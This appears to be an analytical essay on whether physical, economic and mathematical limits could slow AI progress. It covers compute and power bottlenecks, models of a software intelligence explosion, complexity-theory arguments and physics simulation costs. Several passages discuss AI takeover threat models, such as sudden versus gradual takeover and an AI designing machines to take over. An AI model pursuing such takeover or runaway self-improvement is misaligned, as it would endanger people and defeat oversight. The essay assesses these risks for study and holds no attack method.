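Bottlenecks could slow AI long before it nears that ceiling. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each of four bottlenecks would allow by the end of the decade.

| Bottleneck | Largest feasible run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at many linked sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
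| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, which would allow training compute to keep growing fourfold a year until then. It expected power to run short first and then chips.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed about 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts in all. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise numbers to save another factor of two, and runs to last three times as long. The power needed would therefore grow by a factor of only

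5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200,

to nearly 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in the United States were then using about 20 gigawatts on average.

The largest known training sets held about 15 trillion fragments of text, and the indexed web held about 500 trillion, some 30 times as many. Developers usually enlarge a model in step with its data, so the whole web would support a training run with about 900 times as much computing (30 × 30). Images, video and AI-written text could add much more, but nobody knows how useful they will be for training, so the estimated limit from data has a very wide range.

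Communication delay matters because a developer feeds text to a model in batches and must finish one batch before starting the next. A training run of 6 × 10³¹ operations would need about 14 quadrillion fragments of text, or 230 million batches of 60 million fragments each. To finish in nine months, the chips would have to process ten batches a second. In a model of that size, the unavoidable pauses at each layer would already take about a tenth of a second per batch. The speed of light sets a minimum for these delays, but engineers can still shorten them a good deal by connecting the chips differently.

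### The forecast against 2026

The forecast has held up fairly well so far. Epoch AI's trend put the largest training run at about 2 × 10²⁶ operations by the middle of 2025, and training Grok 4 took more than twice that.

Single sites have also grown fast. The record for computing power at one AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, as Epoch AI found, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity doubles every ten. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and as much computing power as 700,000 H100s. By November 2026 the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations needs the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Starting from New Carlisle and doubling every seven months, a single site would get there in

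log₂(20,000,000 / 700,000) × 7 months ≈ 34 months,

or about three years.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the record site. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew at a rate of roughly sixfold a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. The recent growth comes partly from better chips and partly from making more of them. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips than in the second, but their total computing power doubled.

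If the largest runs grew only as fast as this supply, they would need

log(2 × 10²⁹ / 5 × 10²⁶) / log(2.5) ≈ 6.5 years

to get from Grok 4 to 2 × 10²⁹ operations, and would arrive early in 2032 instead of by 2030. A company can keep to the earlier schedule by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to a single run each year, but it cannot do that indefinitely.

A company also has to pay for its computing. The New Carlisle data center cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 for each H100's worth of computing. The equivalent of twenty million H100s would cost $1 trillion at that price, or $250 billion in 2030 if the price halves every two years. A company can raise such sums only from investors who expect a very large return. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips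 or energy. Some investors had doubts by late 2026, when Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong essay, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, around the time natural text runs out. Progress equal to that of the six years after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. The essay says a delay of decades is possible only if AI has not reached some crucial level of ability by then and training models to reason does not give them new general abilities. AI's recent results in mathematics make the second condition look doubtful.

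### Moore's law and the claim that chips have stopped improving

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Ten years later he revised the rate to a doubling every two years. This trend, known as Moore's law, describes what engineers have achieved and is not a law of nature. It has to end eventually, because nobody can make a transistor smaller than an atom.

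For AI developers, the important figure is how much computing a dollar buys. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that this was doubling every two years, a gain of about 1.4-fold a year, while spending on training runs grew 2.5-fold. Multiplying the two gives

2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5,

which is close to the fourfold annual growth in training compute. Measured in orders of magnitude, better chips supplied only about a quarter of the growth, and money supplied the rest.

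Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that even this quarter is ending. He is known for methods that let models run on less memory. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that people who expect superintelligence forget that computing is physical. A chip has to fetch data before using it, and fetching gets slower as the distance grows. Engineers could easily add far more arithmetic circuits to a chip, but the memory could not supply them with data quickly enough.

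Dettmers argues that AI chips' performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on improvements that work only once, such as storing numbers in 16 bits, then 8, then 4. He also argues that steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to provide much of that growth, but now it has to come entirely from more spending, so he expected scaling to continue for only one or two more years. He thinks a superintelligence that tried to improve itself would meet the same diminishing returns, and would fill gaps in what AI can do without setting off runaway improvement.

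The point about number formats is a good one, because a manufacturer starting from four bits can halve the length only twice before reaching a single bit. The data also support his claim that equal gains need repeated doublings of compute. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, each doubling of effective compute adds roughly 4.5 points. But equal gains on an index are not necessarily small in practice. Over the same period, the length of the tasks that AI can finish has grown exponentially.

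Dettmers's argument is weaker where it moves from chips to AI. He points out that two small Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, have nearly matched the leading models without many resources. If so, better software can make up for a shortage of hardware, and an end to progress in chips would not end progress in AI. He also counts a system as generally intelligent only if it can do physical work, which he expects to stay uneconomic for robots outside factories. A machine that surpassed people at research, hacking and persuasion but could not do physical work would not meet his definition, but it might still be dangerous.

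Dan Fu replied the same month. He teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and leads work on chip software at Together AI, a company that sells computing for AI and so has an interest in the answer. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and models in everyday use often manage less than 10%. Developers also trained today's models on older chips, so those models are a poor guide to what the newest and largest clusters will produce. The two debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers again stressed the time and energy needed to move data, and Fu stressed the performance that developers leave unused.

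Raising utilisation from 20% to a perfect 100% would give a factor of five, and moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers in training might double it. That makes one order of magnitude, which fourfold annual growth would use up in

log(10) / log(4) ≈ 1.7 years.

Fu gives good reasons to think that Dettmers expected progress to end too soon, but the room for further gains he describes is small. Neither of them establishes a limit on what AI can do. Dettmers's argument is about the resources that further progress requires, and a large enough requirement could delay a dangerous system without making it impossible.

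### Would scarce computing stop AI from speeding up AI research?

If AI systems did AI research, they could improve the software that makes them capable, and the improved systems could do still better research. This might produce very fast progress on existing chips. The main objection is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so even a million AI researchers would be little use if they spent most of their time waiting for chips.

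Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A delivery firm with one driver for each van gains nothing from adding a second driver, so its elasticity is close to zero. A farmer who can harvest with either many labourers and few machines or few labourers and many machines has a high elasticity. More exactly, if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing and a company responds by using 2% more computing per employee, its elasticity is 2.

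The dividing line is 1. At or above it, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. Below it, progress has a maximum speed, however many researchers there are and however clever they are. In the standard formula, with equal weight on researchers and computing and an elasticity of σ, the greatest possible speed-up is

2^(σ / (1 − σ)).

| Elasticity | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
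| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

A study of American manufacturing put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7, and Epoch AI cited this as a reason to expect runaway software progress to stall. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, so it is risky to apply them when the number of researchers grows a thousandfold. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In one survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one.

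Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than computing as such. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. A sceptic may object that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that more efficient algorithms do not allow more of those. Davidson replies that the largest models have grown faster than the supply of chips over the past decade, so the world can run fewer such experiments, yet algorithms have kept improving.

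His remaining argument relies more on intuition. He finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, since they could design better experiments, stop failed ones early and tune every part of the system. He therefore puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He may be right, but the argument assumes much of what the sceptic disputes.

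Davidson defines a software explosion as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Algorithms now improve about threefold a year, so five orders would normally take

log(10⁵) / log(3) ≈ 10.5 years.

Such an explosion would require progress more than ten times as fast as now, which is impossible if the elasticity is 0.71 but possible if it is 0.83. Davidson puts the chance of an explosion at 10 to 40%.

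A few months later, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI companies themselves. They collected data on wages, staff numbers and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years, and got two contradictory answers.

Their first model treats computing as the input. Computing became much cheaper compared with staff, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1, so AI researchers could largely replace computing. Their second model instead counts experiments close in size to the largest AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive compared with staff, even though computing became cheaper. The companies did not replace experiments with people, and the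 estimate falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Another estimate for OpenAI in the same year puts computing for experiments at nine times that for final training runs, which is 27 times the ratio they assumed. A constant error would not change the elasticity, but if the ratio shifted over time, the second estimate of the elasticity could be badly wrong. Davidson's claim that large experiments have become scarcer implies that the ratio did shift.

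The authors of a later model, who include Whitfill and Wu, avoid choosing between the two. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply together the strengths of the steps in the loop. Better AI makes research more productive, research improves algorithms, and better algorithms make AI more capable. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without any extra people or chips. With their rough estimates for the other steps, one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. The figure since the launch of coding agents has been around 9%, so the product is about

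0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6,

where 6.5 is the strength of the step from algorithms to capability and the step from research to algorithms has a strength of about 1. At 0.6, the loop makes progress faster but cannot sustain an acceleration, because each improvement leads to a further one only 60% as large.

The 9% figure comes from workers' own reports of how much AI helps them. Those reports are unreliable, and the figure has been rising, so Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also expect growth to come in spurts. If AI improved only the part of training in which chips run at half their capacity, it could at most double the speed of that part. Further progress would then depend on the parts that AI could not yet improve.

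*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reaches a more sceptical estimate. It assumes that computing accounts for two thirds of research effort, which cuts the return on extra AI researchers to a third, well below the level needed for an explosion. It sensibly proposes that companies give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how much more slowly the teams with smaller budgets progress. Such an experiment would be far more informative than 27 company-years of patchy data.

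Tasks that only people can do are another possible bottleneck, even if chips are unlimited. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves that, in its model, research capacity cannot exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1 / (1 − σ)),

where L is the human workforce, α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ is now the elasticity between different research tasks. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, research can be at most 100 times as productive as it would be with people alone. At 99%, the maximum is 10,000 times. The last few tasks matter enormously, and the maximum disappears when AI can do them all.

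### What a shortage changes about the danger

All these estimates concern speed. Having to wait for chips or people makes a sudden takeover less likely, as Cannell argued, but a gradual one is still possible. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought a catastrophe this century much less likely if AI progress is slow, but they did not rule it out.

Companies would also still have their existing chips during a shortage of new ones. Carlsmith's central estimate implies that one H100 could do the work of one human brain if its software were as good as the brain's. New Carlisle alone could then run the equivalent of about 700,000 people, with a range of 7,000 to 70 million across his estimates. Whether that many could threaten humanity depends on what they were trying to do and who was watching them, neither of which we can infer from estimates of chip supply.

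Shortages of computing power make AI training easier to control. According to Epoch AI, five companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, so a government that wanted to limit training would have few companies to inspect. The limit would become less effective as algorithms improved. If they kept improving threefold a year, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations could achieve after four years what would take 3⁴ = 81 times as many operations today. The real gain would probably be smaller. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithms have so far improved while computing power was growing, and researchers with a fixed supply might find new methods more slowly.

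## What the theory of hard problems rules out

Extra computing power helps little with a problem that gets harder faster than computers improve. Researchers in computational complexity theory, the mathematics of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, have identified thousands of problems that seem to be like this. Some writers conclude that no AI could far surpass people. In 2024 a group of researchers published what they called a formal proof that creating human-like AI is infeasible in practice.

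### How computer scientists measure difficulty

With a good method, sorting n names takes about n log n comparisons, or about 20 million for a list of a million names. The travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through n cities, is much harder. The obvious method is to measure every possible trip, and the number of trips is

(n − 1)! / 2,

where (n − 1)! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to n − 1.

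| Cities | Possible round trips | Time at a billion trips a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 0.0002 seconds |
| 20 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 2 years |
| 30 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 140 trillion years |

Cleverer methods exist, but the best time limit known to hold for every case still roughly doubles with each extra city. At that rate, a computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 more cities in the same time. If the time grew as n² instead, the same computer could handle about 32 times as many.

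In complexity theory, a method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of problems that have a fast method. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer fast, such as whether a given round trip is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The travelling-salesman problem is NP-hard. No known method is fast on every large case of an NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

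Hardness in this sense describes the worst case, and typical cases can be much easier. The sorting method Quicksort takes about n² steps on the worst lists of n items, while merge sort never takes more than about n log n. Programmers often choose Quicksort anyway, because it is usually faster.

NP-hardness also usually concerns exact answers. The essayist Gwern reports in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that people have found the shortest trip through 85,900 cities, although the number of possible trips has more than 386,000 digits. By 2007 someone had also found a trip through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the best possible length, which is at most 474 extra metres on a journey of 1,000 kilometres.

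### Does designing minds get harder faster than minds get better?

In early 2014 the novelist Ramez Naam wrote two guest posts for fellow novelist Charlie Stross's blog. He argued that an AI would not improve itself to godlike intelligence "in a blink", because the difficulty of designing a mind probably grows faster than the designers' ability. He compared the problem to computational chemistry, which is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times as much computing as it did in the 1950s.

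Naam gave an example, which Gwern quotes. Suppose that a designer of capability c does c units of work in a given time, and that a mind of capability N takes N² units to design. An AI twice as capable as the team that built it has c = 2, so it can design a successor for which

N² = 2, which gives N = √2 ≈ 1.41.

That is only about 70% of the AI's own capability, so self-improvement would fail at the first step.

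The example contains a mistake. By the same rule, the human team, with a capability of 1, could have designed only a mind of capability 1 in that time. The team built a mind of capability 2, so it must have done four units of work. Given as long as the team had, the AI would do eight units and design a mind of capability √8 ≈ 2.83, 41% better than itself. Gwern adds that an AI could always copy itself, so its successor need never be worse.

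Naam's second post used a more consistent model, in which a designer of capability 1 can produce a mind of capability 2. The table shows a simple version in which every generation has the same amount of time and designs from scratch.

| How difficulty grows | Team | First AI | Second | Third | Fourth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to capability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | none |
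| As its square | 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 4 |
| Exponentially | 1 | 2 | 2.69 | 2.99 | 3.10 | 3.15 |

Naam's conclusion still holds after the correction, because capability grows without limit only in the first row. But the model keeps fixed the amount of computing, the number of designers and their time. If 100 times as much computing let each generation do 100 times as much work, the limit would rise from 4 to 400 in the second row, but only from 3.15 to about 8.8 in the third. So the answer depends on how steeply the difficulty grows. Nobody has measured that for minds, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

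The nearest thing to a measurement is Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate that each improvement in AI now leads to a further one about 60% as large, compared with 50% in Naam's square model. They measure capability differently than he does, so the close match may be a coincidence, but it suggests his assumption was not extreme.

A limit on self-improvement also need not fall at human level. In the second row, self-improvement ends at four times the combined ability of the whole team that built the first AI, which could be enough to be dangerous. Naam told Gizmodo, in *Is it time to give up on the singularity*, that he completely believed smarter-than-human AI was possible in principle, but thought it much harder and further away than enthusiasts did.

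In a reply to the two posts, Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, agreed that there would be no sudden takeoff, and gave a further reason. If the first AI needs 10,000 computers, it cannot test many improvements at once. Suppose that it has 1,000 ideas, and that each takes 10 hours of training and two hours of testing. A single round would take

1,000 × 12 = 12,000 hours,

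or about 1.4 years. Hertling expected a slower takeoff instead, in which cheaper hardware would let people run more and more copies. The best chess program already runs on millions of machines, while very strong human players number perhaps a few thousand.

### From hard problems to weak AI

Others have made broader arguments of this type, and Gwern reconstructs the reasoning as a chain of steps, each of which has to hold.

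| Step in the argument | Gwern's objection |
|---|---|
| Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse | The proofs concern exact, general solutions and worst cases, which agents seldom need |
| An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small | People routinely solve very large cases |
| The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger cases than the others | Better code, special chips and more computing can multiply the size |
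| Slightly larger cases bring only slightly greater rewards | In a competition, a small advantage can decide who wins |
| Slightly greater rewards have small long-term effects | Advantages accumulate |
| Even many AIs together would therefore have small effects | Copies of an AI could outnumber people |

The objection to the first step is the most convincing. One planning program scheduled satellites by turning the task into a puzzle with nearly 20 million yes-or-no variables and 70 million conditions. Puzzles of this kind are NP-hard in general, but the program solved this one. An agent can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow white lines or barcodes that someone has put on the floor.

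Gwern's objection to the third step is weaker. If each extra city doubles the difficulty of a problem, a thousandfold speed advantage really does add only ten cities to what can be solved. The advantage helps much more when difficulty grows slowly or an approximate answer is good enough.

For the fourth step, Gwern compares animals. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, and a person has 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron presumably added less than the one before, yet people took over the planet. This shows that diminishing returns can have enormous consequences, but not that another hundredfold increase would matter as much.

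A chess match illustrates the fifth step. On the ratings that Gwern gives, the best chess program of 2016 would be expected to score 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If no game is drawn, its chance of winning at least three games out of five is

0.94⁵ + 5 × 0.94⁴ × 0.06 + 10 × 0.94³ × 0.06² ≈ 99.8%.

Chess on a board of any size is at least as hard as the problems in NP, but that difficulty affects both players. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist whom Gwern quotes, makes the same point about AI in general. If P ≠ NP, that limits every ordinary computer and might plausibly limit the human brain too, but we can't infer from it how they differ. To defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones people inherited from evolution, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

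People manage with such rules all the time. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* describes choosing a rational action in every possible situation as a problem that is intractable in some of its forms, and treats how human thought manages at all as a puzzle. Presumably people solve easier versions or solve it badly, and a machine could do the same.

The difficulty of finding proofs in general does not show that any particular theorem is beyond computers. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, so people who can push forward the boundary of hard problems need never fear for lack of work. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) finds little room to dispute that discovering proofs is inherently difficult,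 as long as the claim concerns a single method for infinitely many cases. But mathematicians want proofs of particular theorems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in about six weeks.

Complexity is still useful evidence of difficulty. Sorting takes n log n steps, so we can safely expect it to be easy. The known methods for simulating quantum systems exactly take exponential time, so we should expect trouble with large molecules. Exceptions usually arise when approximate answers or typical cases are enough, so the best guide to difficulty is how hard it is to approximate a typical case. By that standard many NP-hard problems are manageable, but some problems stay hard.

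Cryptographers look for problems that are hard in the typical case, because a cipher is useless if the typical key is easy to find. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory sets no practical bounds on AI, but it also says that some ciphers will probably defeat even a superintelligence. An attacker doesn't always have to break the cipher. Gwern lists methods that the US National Security Agency used, such as intercepting computers in the post to plant bugs in them, tapping fibre-optic cables and obtaining keys through court orders. The security of most ciphers also rests on a belief that nobody will find a fast attack. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 show that such beliefs can be wrong.

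### A theorem about learning to be human

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more ambitious argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a machine could in principle reproduce it. But they claim to prove that nobody can create such a machine by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

In the thought experiment, an engineer called Dr Ingenia has perfect data on what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Dr Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some maximum length, that picks a human-like action slightly more often than chance would. The method does not have to succeed every time. These conditions are meant to make the task easier than the real one, so that a proof of its difficulty would apply to real engineers too.

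The proof depends on a different problem, which the computer scientist Hirahara had shown to be intractable in 2022. In this problem, a computer receives examples, each a string of digits followed by a 0 or a 1. It is guaranteed that either a short, fast program can predict the last digit every time, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. The computer has to determine which is true.

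Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast way to learn human behaviour. Anyone could run it several times on Hirahara's examples and test the resulting programs on new ones. If one clearly beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if none did, there would almost certainly be no such program. The learning method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which contradicts his result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method exists. In their view, any AI that engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that goes wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks.

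Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the step from human behaviour to Hirahara's examples. The proof requires a method that works on any data a computer could generate efficiently, including data much stranger than human behaviour. A method that learns human behaviour need not work on Hirahara's examples at all.

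For example, suppose each situation is a random string of digits, and the correct response is one digit of that string's encryption under a secret key. A short program predicts every response perfectly, because it is the cipher with the key written into it. But to find that program, a learner would have to break the cipher. So if secure ciphers exist, no fast method can learn everything. Computer scientists have known about limits like this since the 1980s. Machines may still be able to learn human behaviour, because it has a great deal of structure. Someone learning to predict human chess moves, for instance, can rule out nearly all conceivable moves from the rules alone.

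Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would imply that tasks computers can already learn are intractable. Its mathematics uses no facts about people, so "human behaviour" could be replaced by the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that neural networks learned to classify in 2012, or even by whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The same proof would then show that learning to tell light pictures from dark ones is intractable, though a beginner could write a program that learns it.

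The proof may be repairable, but Guerzhoy sees serious obstacles. A repair would first need an exact definition of human-like behaviour. It would also have to cover learning methods that suit the data, such as image networks, which succeed because they are built on the assumption that nearby parts of a picture are related. Concentrating on the hardest things people do, such as long calculations, might not help, because people usually do those on paper, and a learner shown the intermediate steps would have an easier job. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human-like AI infeasible, and does not claim to have proved it feasible.

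Even a repaired proof would have little bearing on danger, because it would concern how closely a machine can imitate people. A system that is far better than people at hacking or research could be dangerous without resembling them. Van Rooij and colleagues, who are cognitive scientists and computer scientists, mainly want to stop researchers from treating AI systems as models of the mind, and their warning doesn't depend on the theorem.

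A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), argues from the fact that people exist. If the Earth produced creatures that use language, and P ≠ NP makes producing such creatures intractable, then something exponentially unlikely must have happened. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has reason to doubt one of the assumptions. The argument is a good reason to distrust proofs that minds are impossible to produce, but it is little evidence that engineers can produce one quickly, because evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, and it did not learn from records of human behaviour.

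The paper also sorts other prominent arguments for scepticism about language models by the kind of limit they imply. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of them claim that a network could represent human-level language but could not learn it from a feasible amount of data. This might be true, but it is a conjecture about particular learning methods and data, and an outsider should not mistake it for a theorem.

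### Which limits are proved and which are only believed

Most claims that a problem is intractable depend on P ≠ NP or a similar conjecture, and experts have been wrong about how many steps a problem requires. Around 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least about n² steps, as the method taught in schools does. Within about a week a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found a method that takes about n^1.585 steps. For two 1,000-digit numbers, that reduces a million steps to roughly 57,000.

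Later methods got down to about n log n steps, which was also widely believed to be the best possible, according to a 2026 note on the newest algorithm by the mathematician David Harvey. OpenAI disproved this on 6 October 2026 by publishing AI-generated algorithms that multiply in very slightly fewer steps, as Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The same work sped up the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies.

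In November OpenAI settled how much faster the Fourier transform could get. Andreas Maier explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) that, in the standard model of such calculations, it takes about n√(log n) operations and no method can do better. For a signal with a million values, log₂ n is about 20. Leaving constant factors aside, the greatest possible saving over n log n in this model is therefore a factor of about

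20 / √20 ≈ 4.5.

On a real computer, constant factors could easily cancel that saving, so an engineer might never notice that a proved limit had replaced a mistaken one.

A proved limit may also apply to only one method. Companies use linear programming to plan production and deliveries. A common way to do it, the simplex method, moves from corner to corner along the edges of a many-dimensional shape until it reaches the best plan. According to Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), OpenAI released a disproof of the conjecture that a short path of edges always joins any two corners. The simplex method must therefore be slow on some problems when it starts from an unlucky corner, whichever edges it follows, although it is fast on nearly all the problems companies have. Other methods don't follow the edges, and on the same day OpenAI released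 one that takes a manageable number of arithmetic steps on every problem, however many digits the numbers have.

The year's clearest new limit concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the permanent is ad + bc, and the better-known determinant is ad − bc. The two also differ only in their plus and minus signs in larger tables. But a computer can find the determinant of a table with 100 rows in about a million steps, while the best known methods for the permanent take about 10³².

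Computer scientists had suspected since the late 1970s that no fast method for the permanent exists, a conjecture they call VP ≠ VNP. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that it is true, as Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). No method that only adds and multiplies can calculate the permanent while keeping the number of steps below a fixed power of the table's size. This limit applies even to a superintelligence, but it covers only methods of that kind and only exact answers. For tables without negative numbers, computer scientists have had a fast way to approximate the permanent since 2001. It is also hard to think of a catastrophe that would require calculating a large permanent exactly.

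VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but it does not settle P versus NP, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply. For example, they can inspect a number's digits. P versus NP was apparently still open in late November, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called the new proof the most important complexity result of the year "for now".

A proof that P ≠ NP would confirm what most researchers already assume, and would not change how machines compare with people. A proof that P = NP would be a shock, but it might not provide a practical way to solve hard problems. In theory, a running time of n¹⁰ counts as fast and 1.01ⁿ counts as slow, yet for n = 1,000 the first is 10³⁰ steps and the second is about 21,000. If the proof did provide a practical method, whoever had it could break much of today's encryption and solve planning problems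 that no one can solve now. Aaronson thinks P = NP might bring a robot uprising closer but would not guarantee one.

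## Whether advanced AI could skip experiments

Some claims of AI danger are based on the assumption that a superintelligence could work out a new technology by thought alone, get it right the first time and use it before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky has described one such scenario, in which an AI designs microscopic machines from theory and needs people only to make the first ones. An AI that could skip the usual years of trial and error could take over very quickly. In 2023 titotal, a computational physicist, objected that knowing the laws of physics is very different from being able to calculate with them.

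### The cost of an exact answer

titotal's example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. For a pure crystal, it follows in principle from a single equation, the Schrödinger equation. But electrons repel one another, so an exact description needs a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons together.

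Suppose a computer divides space into ten points in each of three directions, so that an electron could be at any of 1,000 points. Two electrons then have 1,000² possible arrangements. The 28 electrons in the smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, have

1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴,

about ten thousand times the number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer could even store that description. Each extra electron multiplies it by another thousand, so faster computers hardly help.

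Physicists therefore use approximations, most commonly density functional theory (DFT). DFT uses only the density of electrons at each point, which takes 1,000 numbers on this grid instead of 10⁸⁴. It would be exact if physicists knew the formula for one remaining term, which covers some of the electrons' effects on one another, but they have to approximate it. In the simplest version of DFT, computing time grows as N³, where N is the number of electrons. With a more accurate method called GW, it traditionally grows as N⁴. titotal assumed that a computer with 128 processor cores takes one minute to handle 100 electrons with simple DFT and, ignoring constant factors, 100 minutes with GW.

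| Electrons | Simple DFT (N³) | GW (N⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Both methods count as fast in complexity theory, unlike any known method for an NP-hard problem, but a calculation that takes 19,000 years is too slow to be useful.

Waiting longer would not guarantee a good answer either. titotal concluded that no practical method can reliably calculate the band gap of any new material to within 1%. Simple DFT is often wrong by a factor of two, and even one of the best GW calculations missed the band gap of diamond by 8%. titotal also warned against assuming that a superintelligence would find a better approximation, because mathematics limits how accurate an answer can be in a given time. That is true, but nobody knows where the limit lies, and researchers have already found better methods than the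 ones in the table.

### Faster and more accurate approximations

The 19,000-year estimate assumes that the cost grows as N⁴. *StochasticGW-GPU* (Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaces many of the sums in GW with random samples, and the cost of this method grows only slightly faster than N. For a cluster of silicon and hydrogen with 35,144 electrons, computing each of the two energies that define the band gap took about 45 minutes on 1,024 graphics chips, whereas titotal's formula gives about three million years on titotal's computer.

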